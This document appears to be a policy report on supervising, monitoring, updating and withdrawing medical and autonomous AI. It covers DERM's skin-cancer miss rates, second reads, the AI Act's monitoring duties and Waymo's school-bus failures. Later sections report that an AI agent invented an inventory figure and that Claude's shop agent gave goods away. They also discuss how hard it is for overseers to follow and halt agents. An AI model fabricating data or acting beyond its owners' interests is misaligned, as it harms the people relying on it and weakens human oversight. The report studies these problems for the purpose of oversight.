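The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals. The committee correctly concluded that it had no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but studies like these could easily have failed to detect a difference. The DERM-005 percentages are consistent with 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the teledermatologists two. If both methods really find 95 per cent of cancers, a study would need about 650 cancers in each of two separate groups to have a four-in-five chance of showing that DERM is no more than three percentage points worse.

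The committee was concerned that a single dermatologist supplied the reference diagnosis for lesions that were not biopsied in DERM-003. The company's own NHS data show 97 per cent sensitivity for all skin cancers and 95 per cent for melanoma, the most dangerous common type. These data cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 came from hospital use of a recent version and had final diagnoses that NICE could use.

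The committee originally asked for better evidence comparing DERM with an established teledermatology service. In March 2026 NICE reclassified that comparison from "essential" to supporting evidence, saying that good indirect evidence exists. DERM could now receive a permanent recommendation even if no one has established whether it misses more cancers than the dermatologists it replaces.

Skin Analytics also advertises 99.8 per cent accuracy in ruling out cancer, against 98.9 per cent for dermatologists. Health Tech Digital explains that the first figure is the negative predictive value for melanoma, or the share of cleared patients who do not have melanoma. This is useful to a patient who has just been discharged, but it is a poor measure of skill because it depends on how rare the disease is. If one patient in a hundred had melanoma, a program that cleared people at random would score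 99 per cent, which is higher than the dermatologists' figure. The dermatologists' figure comes from a pooled analysis of other studies, described in *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*. If melanoma was more common among the patients in those studies, dermatologists as skilled as the program would have scored lower than it did.

### What a second read adds

NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95 to about 98 per cent. Because the second reader reviews only cases the AI has cleared, her errors lead to extra appointments rather than additional missed cancers.

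At the trusts that Thomas and colleagues studied, second readers overturned 40 to 50 per cent of DERM's discharges, although few of those patients can have had cancer. The readers were clearly not approving DERM's decisions automatically. But a doctor who discharges a patient after looking at a photograph may be blamed for a missed melanoma, while nobody will blame her for an unnecessary appointment.

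Suppose a hospital has 10,000 urgent referrals a year and DERM can assess 7,500 of them, of which 6 per cent are cancer. Suppose also that DERM's specificity is 42 per cent, the real-world figure in the company's economic model.

| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among assessed patients | 450 | 450 |
| Cancers missed | About 22 | 9 |
| Patients DERM clears | About 2,980 | About 2,980 |
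| Of these, patients the reader sends on | 0 | About 1,190 to 1,490 |

The second read finds 13 or 14 more cancers a year and requires roughly 90 to 110 extra appointments for each. The company charges £17 for its own dermatologist to read a case, which adds about £50,000 a year. Skin Analytics similarly estimates that a hospital of this size would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping the second read.

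Whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra appointments depends on the type of cancer and who else is waiting. Many skin cancers are basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread and seldom do great harm after a few months' delay, but a missed melanoma can kill. Every patient referred unnecessarily also takes an appointment from someone else in the queue, who may have cancer too. A hospital that drops the second read to shorten its waiting list should check that the list gets shorter.

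### Patients with black or brown skin

NICE keeps the second read for people with black or brown skin because it has too little evidence about them. No participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1 per cent of those in DERM-005 did. The company's more recent NHS data show no missed cancers in people with the two darkest of six standard skin types, but NICE considers the numbers too small to be conclusive.

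More data on Black and Asian patients will come slowly, because they account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses. Health Tech Digital says services using DERM had found 15,500 skin cancers by 2025. If 0.5 per cent of those were in Black and Asian patients, that would be fewer than 80 cancers. Even if DERM had missed none of them, its true miss rate for these patients could still be nearly 4 per cent.

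Skin Analytics told NICE that health professionals are also less accurate when they assess lesions in these groups. A second reader may therefore be less help to the patients the rule is meant to protect, and nobody appears to have measured how many of DERM's misses a second reader would catch. Keeping the second read is still sensible because it can only add to the cancers found, and the company says the rule affects just 2 to 4 per cent of patients. Second reads also produce the disagreements and follow-up that NICE needs to settle the question.

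People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer. DERM cannot assess these lesions, and they normally go straight to a dermatologist. Staff who photograph one by mistake would be using DERM outside its operating conditions, whatever the patient's skin tone.

The certificate contains no such restriction on skin type. Skin Analytics says that DERM is "appropriately regulated" to discharge patients of every skin type by itself, and tells hospitals that NICE's measures are guidance they can consider locally. Its software can automatically send the affected cases to a reviewer if a hospital chooses this.

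### What worries dermatologists

The British Association of Dermatologists accepts that AI could improve skin care, but says introducing it must not worsen existing pressures or inequalities. In December 2022, it objected publicly in a letter on the use of AI for urgent referrals. Skin Analytics said in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it was "extremely disappointed" and complained that the Association had not taken up offers to discuss DERM's results.

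Clinical experts who advised NICE said DERM could add to the pressure on services because it recognises only a limited range of benign conditions, while a dermatologist who rules out cancer can often diagnose and treat what the patient does have. A man with a painful inflammatory rash might be cleared of cancer, move from the urgent queue to the routine one and wait months for a diagnosis. DERM would have worked as intended, but the dermatology department's figures would overstate the work saved.

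Skin Analytics' main reply is that patients are already waiting. Its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) cites 17,454 urgent patients who waited more than four weeks for a first assessment in one quarter. This is a good argument against comparing DERM with an ideal service in which a dermatologist sees everyone promptly, but it does not address the objection about the routine queue. For that reason, NICE now treats the effect on the whole service as essential evidence.

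In interviews with 21 people offered DERM at four sites, most were very satisfied, particularly with the speed, but some said it mattered to them to know that a professional would review the result. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people discharged by AI alone might not believe the result and would go back to their GP.

### How many cases show a low miss rate

If a product misses a share *p* of diseased cases, the probability that it misses none of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

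(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system misses none of 30 diseased cases, its true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 diseased cases with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

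Only people with the disease count towards the total, so a study needs about 15,000 people to include 300 cases when prevalence is 2 per cent. For urgent skin referrals, where prevalence is 6 per cent, it needs 5,000. Researchers would have to follow about 60,000 skin cancer diagnoses in the general population to include 300 in people from Black and Asian groups.

The cases must also be representative. Results on 300 obvious basal cell carcinomas are little evidence of how well the AI performs on early melanoma, so a claim about melanoma needs 300 melanomas. If one in a hundred assessed lesions is a melanoma, the hospital that assesses 7,500 patients a year would need four years to collect them.

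### Can one hospital have "local confidence"?

The table applies the rule to a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year and one with 2,000, using the same assumptions as before. It shows the highest miss rate that would still be plausible at each hospital if DERM missed nothing.

| Period of second reads | Cancers, larger hospital | Upper limit | Cancers, smaller hospital | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
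| 4 weeks | 35 | 8.2 per cent | 7 | 35 per cent |
| 6 months | 225 | 1.3 per cent | 45 | 6.4 per cent |
| 12 months | 450 | 0.7 per cent | 90 | 3.3 per cent |

Skin Analytics says a new hospital can complete the rollout in a few weeks. At the smaller hospital, a program that misses one cancer in ten on average would have almost a 50% chance of missing none in its first month. After such a month, staff would feel confident in the program but would have learned almost nothing about its sensitivity.

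The larger hospital could collect 300 cancers in eight months, but DERM would not pass a test with a 1 per cent limit on missed cancers. On the published figures it misses about 3 to 6 per cent, so the hospital would expect 9 to 18 misses. Dermatologists miss a similar share, so the 1 per cent limit is unreasonable for DERM unless the health service also applies it to doctors. A fairer test would set in advance how much worse than teledermatology DERM may perform, but it would need even more cancers.

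It is also hard to know when DERM has missed a cancer. A second reader may make the same mistake as DERM, and a patient whom both clear has no biopsy, so her cancer is found only when she returns, perhaps a year later at another hospital. A period of second reads therefore shows how often the readers disagree with DERM, but not how many cancers DERM misses. To find the missed cancers, someone has to link discharged patients to later diagnoses, for instance through England's national cancer registry, which NICE names as a possible source.

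Local confidence is a reasonable test of how well a hospital's staff photograph and select lesions. The algorithm is the same at every hospital, but different people take the photographs. A few hundred cases are enough to show whether the pictures are usable and whether staff are sending lesions that DERM should not assess. With 400 referrals, for example, a hospital can estimate the share of ineligible lesions to within about four percentage points and compare it with the usual 25 per cent. Skin Analytics describes the initial period mainly as practice in taking good pictures and applying the exclusion rules.

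The sensible division of work is to establish accuracy nationally, with pooled data, and to check photographs and procedures locally. This is consistent with NHS England's reference to confidence in "implementation practices". But it requires the national evidence to be complete. NHS England wants hospitals to collect data with the company, whereas Skin Analytics tells hospitals that it alone has a duty to generate evidence and that they need not take part. If only well-run departments volunteer, the pooled figures will overstate DERM's accuracy.

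### Three other ways to withdraw supervision

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to work without a human reader from the start, so its maker did not phase out supervision gradually. The authorisation followed one trial with 819 complete results, in which the program had a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent and a specificity of 89.5 per cent.

Its miss rate was therefore about 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 18 per cent. That would be alarming for melanoma, but the yearly repeat test gives the program another chance to catch retinopathy. If its errors were independent, it would miss the same person twice in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. They probably are not, because the program may misread the same eye again. DERM's patients are advised to watch the lesion but have no scheduled repeat test.

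ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, takes a more cautious approach. It writes a final report only for chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Before it reports alone at a hospital, it goes through an audit on old X-rays and then a period in which radiologists check its reports. The audit is useful because it poses no risk to patients and can include far more cases of disease than a few weeks of supervised use would.

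Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals (*Radiology*, 2023). It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and 616 of 617 with critical findings. By the rule for a single miss, the upper limit on its miss rate for critical findings is about 0.8 per cent, so ChestLink met the 1 per cent standard in this sample. But it cleared only 120 X-rays, or 7.8 per cent of the total. A maker can usually lower the miss rate by letting the product act alone less often, which is a good first step for a product with little evidence behind it.

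In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to pilot an AI system that could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, not including controlled painkillers or drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handled that class alone. Counting by class is a good idea because thousands of safe renewals of one drug do not show that the system can safely renew another.

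Completing 250 renewals without an error is limited evidence that the system catches the most dangerous cases. It puts an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the overall error rate, but most renewals are routine. The danger is that the system will renew a prescription it should refuse, perhaps because the patient has started a new drug that interacts with the old one. If 2 per cent of requests should be refused, the 250 contain about five such patients. A system that caught all five might still miss up to 45 per cent of such patients in wider use. The state could get better evidence by adding several hundred test cases that the system should refuse.

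| Product | What it decides alone | What people still handle | When supervision ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | Discharge of lesions it labels benign | Suspicious and ineligible lesions, and clearances in black or brown skin | When each hospital has "local confidence" |
| LumineticsCore | Referral or a repeat test in a year | Failed photographs and the examination of referred patients | Before sale, after one trial |
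| ChestLink | Reports on X-rays with no abnormality | All other X-rays | After an audit and a supervised period |
| Utah's renewals | Renewal of listed drugs | Excluded drugs and the early cases | After 250 reviewed renewals in each class |

### Learner plates for medical AI

On 10 September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed that regulators authorise new AI models in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation after showing that they are safe and work well in practice. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage could take place with healthcare providers that have shown they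 are ready for AI, under additional risk controls.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October. On this one, it has committed only to exploring new pathways, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It plans to publish a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027.

DERM received a certificate for autonomous use, and NICE and NHS England then advised hospitals to keep some supervision for a while. A hospital that ignores this advice is still using a certified product. Under staged authorisation, the regulator could authorise only supervised use at first, so a hospital that dropped the reviewer early would be using the product outside its authorisation. Makers could also start collecting evidence from real patients before they had enough for full approval.

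The regulator could tell developers in advance what a product like DERM must show, just as learner drivers are told what their test involves. It could set a maximum miss rate, or a margin against dermatologists, and state how many cancers the evidence must include. Ten hospitals that each assessed 500 patients would together supply about 300 cancers, more than any one of them could supply in a few weeks. The regulator would also have to say how long to follow the patients whom the product cleared, and which groups need separate evidence before the second read can end for them.

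The choice of hospitals could bias the result. Those that can show they are ready for AI probably have better cameras and more experienced staff, so a product could pass its test there but do worse elsewhere. Before granting full authorisation, the regulator should also require results from ordinary hospitals, including some where a busy healthcare assistant takes the pictures.

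## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the product

When a hospital ends the second read, nobody looks again at a cleared patient's photograph unless someone arranges it. The maker and the hospital then need more than one kind of record to learn what a person checking each case might have noticed.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which version ran, on what input and with what result | Whether the result was right |
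| Outcome data, such as a cancer registry | Disease in people the product cleared | Recent cases, and people who never had a diagnosis |
| Audit samples | Errors that nobody has complained about | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Complaints | Harm and near-misses that left no trace in the logs | Errors that the person affected cannot recognise |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, in enough detail to investigate | Harm that nobody has connected with the product |

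Logs are the cheapest of these, but they must be kept long enough to be available when someone needs them. The AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers can be too short, since a missed melanoma may take longer than that to come to light. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for enquiry in May 2026. Where harm is irreversible, it would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Buyers can already include the same requirement in their contracts.

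### Why performance changes after approval

A product's performance can get worse even if nobody changes the product. A skin-cancer tool receives pictures of different lesions when pharmacies join hospitals in sending them. A phone maker may change how its camera sharpens images, or a city may rebuild a junction that driverless cars use every day. Staff who carefully excluded unsuitable lesions in the first month may be less strict by the tenth. Updates from the product's maker can also cause new faults while fixing old ones.

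A change in the patients tested can raise the share of cleared people who have cancer, even if the software still catches the same proportion of cancers. If cancer becomes three times as common among those tested, that share roughly triples. The hospital might then need a lower threshold for referral, or a second read, since retraining would not necessarily help.

The correct answers (labels) arrive late or never for the cases that matter most. When a diagnostic tool such as DERM flags a patient, a biopsy can soon settle the diagnosis, but patients it clears do not have one. Monitoring that relies on confirmed diagnoses therefore counts false alarms fairly well but hardly counts missed cases at all. Monitoring of driverless cars has a similar gap, because a dangerous manoeuvre that causes no collision may look like ordinary driving in the data.

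Inputs are available immediately, so it makes sense to monitor them too. AESIA's (2025) guide to post-market monitoring describes a system that records indicators, sends an alert when one leaves its set range and lets analysts investigate. In its invented example, a company uses AI to assess staff for promotion. An alert reports a shift in the ethnic mix of the employees assessed, and the team that investigates finds that the system disadvantages some groups. The shift helped the team decide where to look, although it did not prove that anything was wrong.

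### Finding a miss rate that has tripled

Suppose that a tool clears 1,000 cases a week, and that 0.1 per cent of them, or one a week, are people with the disease. Then the rate rises to 0.3 per cent, or three a week. Auditors read a random 50 cleared cases every week and recognise every miss they see. The number of cases they must read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss is the *n* for which

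(1 − 0.003)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 997.

At 50 a week, that takes about 20 weeks. By then the tool has missed about 60 people, 40 more than at the old rate.

Even then, one miss is weak evidence that the rate has risen, because auditors would still have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one in 1,000 cases at the old rate. To tell the two rates apart, they need to read about 3,000 cases and raise the alarm if they find seven or more misses. This rule detects the higher rate 79 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 3 per cent of the time. Reading that many cases takes more than a year at 50 a week.

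The table compares this with other methods, using two invented assumptions. The first is that the 50 cases closest to the tool's referral threshold contain 40 per cent of each week's misses. The second is that half of the missed patients receive a correct diagnosis six months later and the rest never appear in the records.

| What auditors check | Cases read per week | Weeks to a 95 per cent chance of seeing one miss | Weeks to tell the two rates apart |
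|---|---|---|---|
| A random 50 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| A random 200 | 200 | 5 | 15 |
| Every cleared case | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| The 50 most uncertain cases | 50 | 3 | 8 |
| Later diagnoses of everyone cleared | None | 28 | 32 |

Auditors find the most errors for their effort by reading the uncertain cases, but this method can completely miss a new kind of fault. If a dirty lens hides the lesion, the tool may classify the skin as healthy with high confidence, and the case never reaches the auditors. They also cannot calculate the overall miss rate from uncertain cases alone. They therefore need to read some random cases as well.

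Checking cleared patients' medical records for later diagnoses covers all of those patients and can reveal errors that an expert reading the same photograph would repeat. But it is slow, it requires a lawful way to match records, and some of the cancers it finds will have developed after the test.

A hospital could combine these methods by reading a few random cases and a larger number of uncertain ones each week, and linking all cleared patients to the cancer registry. It could also keep a reader available to check every clearance for three weeks if the share of cleared cases or the quality of the photographs suddenly changed. At two minutes a case, this full review would take about 33 hours a week. All these reading times double if the reader recognises only half of the misses.

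Hospitals can also pool their results. Ten hospitals that each read 50 random cases a week could tell the two rates apart in six weeks instead of 60, if the fault is in the software they share. A fault in one hospital's camera would barely change the pooled figures, so someone also has to examine each site's results separately.

### What the monitoring rules require

The provider is best placed to pool results, and Article 72 of the AI Act gives it the main duty to monitor. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Waiting for complaints would not satisfy that wording. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but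 the article sets no sample size and does not expressly require anyone to follow up cleared cases.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026. After the Omnibus, it only has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. Makers of medical devices may add the required elements to the monitoring plan they already have under device law, if this gives equivalent protection.

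It is unclear when these duties will take effect in practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* dates them from 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. That is consistent with the text of the Act, because the Omnibus postponed only the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the main requirements and duties for them. But a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so a regulator would struggle to enforce Article 72 until those requirements apply.

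Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include serious harm to health that the system causes indirectly, which could cover a delayed diagnosis. For medical devices, however, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries and deaths to device law.

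The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule matters for software because a provider can update every unit overnight and erase the faulty version. If it kept a working copy of each released version, it could repair a fault quickly and still preserve the evidence. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline.

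All these reporting deadlines depend on somebody knowing about the incident. If a tool misses a cancer and the patient dies of it two years later, the death may never be reported because nobody connects it to the tool.

Deployers have to monitor too. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. A deployer must also suspend a product that may present a risk, whether or not it can reach the provider. AESIA's guide mentions suspension only for a deployer that cannot contact the provider. A hospital that followed the guide literally might keep using the product while waiting for the provider to respond, even though the law requires it to stop.

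The UK has no equivalent yet for AI in general, but its National Commission wants one for medical AI. MHRA reports that the Commission recommended continuous, real-world monitoring of devices throughout their working life instead of a single approval, and stronger enforcement powers. The public would be able to look up a particular device's safety record, including adverse incidents. HTN adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly, would have a process for reporting degradation, and could face fines for breaking the law. In the Commission's call for evidence, 65 per cent of respondents said that post-market surveillance needed to improve.

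Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, doubts that regulation alone will be enough. She thinks the test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The audit figures support her view. A hospital with no spare reader cannot carry out a full review, even if the regulator requires one.

### Changing the product after approval

Monitoring is of little use if the maker cannot fix the problems it reveals. But each fix makes the product slightly different from the one an assessor approved. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. A substantial modification is an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

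Replacing a server would normally not count as a substantial modification. Retraining a skin-cancer tool on new pictures probably would, if nobody had planned it and it affected accuracy. Extending the tool to children would also count, because it would alter the tool's intended purpose. A deployer that makes a substantial modification, perhaps by changing the threshold for referral, takes on the provider's duties.

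Under this definition, a fall in performance caused by new patients or a new road layout is not a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The certificate can therefore remain valid while the product gets steadily worse, and only monitoring is likely to reveal the decline.

Under Article 43(4), a continually learning system doesn't need reassessment for changes that its provider described in the original documentation. Providers of other systems can avoid reassessment in a similar way, because the general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change foreseen in the original assessment. But a description such as "the tool may improve over time" covers almost any change, so an assessor should insist on limits and on tests that the new version has to pass.

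The FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit power to approve such plans in 2022. In the August 2025 version of its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device stays within its intended use. The 2018 protocol for IDx-DR was an early step towards such plans.

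A useful entry in a plan might say that the maker will retrain the tool every six months and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of test cases, both overall and in each patient group. The maker should replace some of those cases regularly, because if it tests every version on the same ones, it will gradually choose versions that happen to suit them. It should also release the update at a few hospitals first and be able to restore the old version within hours.

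The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed adding monitoring to such plans. Its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting* (2026) records that commissioners agreed they need to consider how post-market surveillance could supply evidence as a system changes. Adding monitoring would be a clear improvement because it shows whether the new version works on patients seen after release, not just on the stored cases used to test it beforehand.

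### Should certificates expire?

Under the AI Act, certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for systems covered by Annex I and four years for those in Annex III, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend them. The proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would replace the current five-year cycles with open-ended certificates. Trevino reports in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the whole package should cut the administrative burden by about 30 per cent and save more than €3 billion a year. The Parliament's plenary vote is due around the new year.

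Supporters can point out that a renewal date five years away has no connection with when a product goes wrong. Software may go through dozens of versions in that time, and notified bodies busy renewing old certificates have less time for new products and real problems. Nobody should rely on renewal to find a fault. In the audit example, one that appeared just after certification and lasted until renewal would cause 520 additional misses at a single site.

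The argument for keeping a fixed term is that an outsider must review the product again even when nobody has complained. This is especially valuable for a product that clears people without a human check, because its errors produce few complaints. A maker with weak monitoring has little to report, and without a renewal date that might continue for a decade. Trevino objects to three other changes in the package because each removes an external checkpoint but leaves the underlying obligation in place. The same objection applies to open-ended certificates.

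The reform would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's own five-year limit would no longer apply directly. Parliament could accept open-ended certificates but require an outside review of the monitoring data, including the follow-up of cleared cases, at least once a year. A review after a set number of software changes or a marked change in the patients would also be better timed than one every five years.

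### School buses in Austin

People outside Waymo exposed a fault in its cars. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for such a bus. A local television station broadcast a video, according to Michigan Public (2025), and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October because of the media report.

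FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the Atlanta incident also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search the recordings from its own buses. The district found that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses since the first week of the school year in August. Its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who do this, so it had evidence independent of the cars, which might not report an error when they misjudge a stopped bus and drive on without hitting anyone.

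Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied with a list of 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo's letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. The hours were 5.20 to 9.30 am and 3 to 7 pm, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

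On 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles. In the United States a recall can consist of a software update, and the cars stayed in service. Waymo said that an update in mid-November had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, and that nobody had been injured. Checking that comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met as well as how many they had passed.

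Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the recall. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported on 20 January that the district's count had reached 24. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one of the later cases, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

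Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers on that street did not set a high standard. But the case shows why a company should test a repair together with the people involved. The car had recognised that it might have to wait, but a human's answer then caused the violation. A test of the software alone could have missed this.

The incident happened at 7.55 am, within the hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid, so the company had evidently kept driving at those times. Stopping would have inconvenienced passengers, and some of them would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass buses. But Waymo knew of a repeated fault that could kill a child, and it could have avoided most of the risk by keeping its cars away from school bus routes for a few hours a day until independent recordings showed that the repair worked. The district had the best evidence, but it could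 only ask Waymo to do this. In March 2026 the NTSB's investigation was still open.

### Triggers and the people who act on them

An organisation should decide in advance what evidence will lead it to restrict a product and who has the power to do so, because after an incident the people deciding have reasons to wait for more data. The following triggers would suit the tool in the audit example, with a second read available when needed.

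| Action | Example of a trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Restore supervision | The share of cleared cases leaves its usual range, or random audits find two misses in four weeks | The hospital's clinical lead for the tool, on the same day |
| Narrow the operating conditions | Errors cluster in one camera model or patient group | The clinical lead for her own hospital, or the provider's head of safety for all of them |
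| Suspend use | The tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, or monitoring data stop arriving | The overseer on duty, without asking management |
| Withdraw the product and recall it | The provider cannot find the cause, or its repair fails | The provider's chief executive, or the market surveillance authority if she does not act |

Each role needs a named person and a deputy, because naming only an institution, such as "the hospital", leaves it unclear who should answer a call on a Sunday. For a fleet of vehicles, the operator's duty manager could have the power to suspend the fleet, and its head of safety could have the power to stop the vehicles from running in an area or at certain hours.

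The trigger of two misses in four weeks relies on a sample of only 200 cases. At the old miss rate, it would give a false alarm in about 2 per cent of four-week periods. It would detect a tenfold rise in the miss rate in six periods out of ten, but a threefold rise in only one out of eight. The trigger is useful for detecting large failures, but the hospital still needs linked outcomes and pooled data to find smaller ones.

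Under the AI Act, a withdrawal only keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching new users. A recall takes the system out of service where people already use it, or disables it. A provider that announces a withdrawal may therefore leave hundreds of hospitals with the faulty version. A notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by the body's deadline. The market surveillance authority can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and give the provider up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, the tool in the example would clear another 3,000 people at one hospital, so the hospital has to be able to act first.

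Suspending the tool should be easier than restarting it. Before a restart, the clinical lead should have to sign for a version that has passed a test reproducing the fault. A reader should then check every clearance for the first three weeks.

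## Software agents with no fixed task

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by operating other software. If a user asks it to arrange a conference or pay the month's supplier invoices, it plans the steps, carries them out and changes the plan if one fails. DERM does one job on one kind of picture, so researchers could count how many cancers it found. But a user may give an agent a task that nobody had thought of when the maker tested the agent.

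A certificate covers a product with a stated purpose, under stated operating conditions and in a particular version. The customer often decides an agent's purpose after buying it, and describes it in a sentence or two. The operating conditions include every tool the customer connects, and the owners of those tools can change them without notice. The version can also change, because many agents run on a general-purpose model that another company may update. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the model's maker cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting.

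In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But it did badly when it ran a shop in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it ended up more than $1,000 in the red, let a games console go for nothing and ordered live fish. Although the task had not changed, good results in one office were poor evidence of how the agent would do in another.

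Agents act quickly, and one mistake can cause others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of an agent inventing an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. If those steps include signing a contract or emailing a customer, nobody can fully undo them.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

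The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The law firm Steptoe notes that the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not its technology. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties.

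According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, if an agent's instructions explained how to shortlist applicants, its maker could not avoid the high-risk classification by adding a line to the terms of service.

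Nannini and colleagues suggest that the maker of an agent with no fixed task either restrict its purpose, both by contract and technically, or design it for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. A technical restriction is more convincing than a contractual one, because an agent with no access to recruitment software is much less likely to end up choosing staff.

A customer can also change an agent's status. A finance department that uses its general-purpose agent to rank job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. Since the 2026 Omnibus, the original provider has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. That exception could leave the finance department responsible for a system it cannot examine.

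Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Unless the drift can be traced, nobody can tell whether it is a substantial modification.

### Following an agent and halting it

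Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) assume a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer can monitor an agent and interpret its output only if she can follow its behaviour as it happens. But agents may work faster than any person, sometimes in groups, and people have a limited understanding of how they reach decisions. Reversing an output and halting the system in a safe state must also be technically possible. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if somebody foresaw those events, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

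The argument is strongest on understanding and reversal. It is weaker on halting, because a person can stop an agent by hand without a list of foreseen events, and a company can often halt its own agent by revoking the agent's passwords. The difficulty for the person is knowing when to stop the agent.

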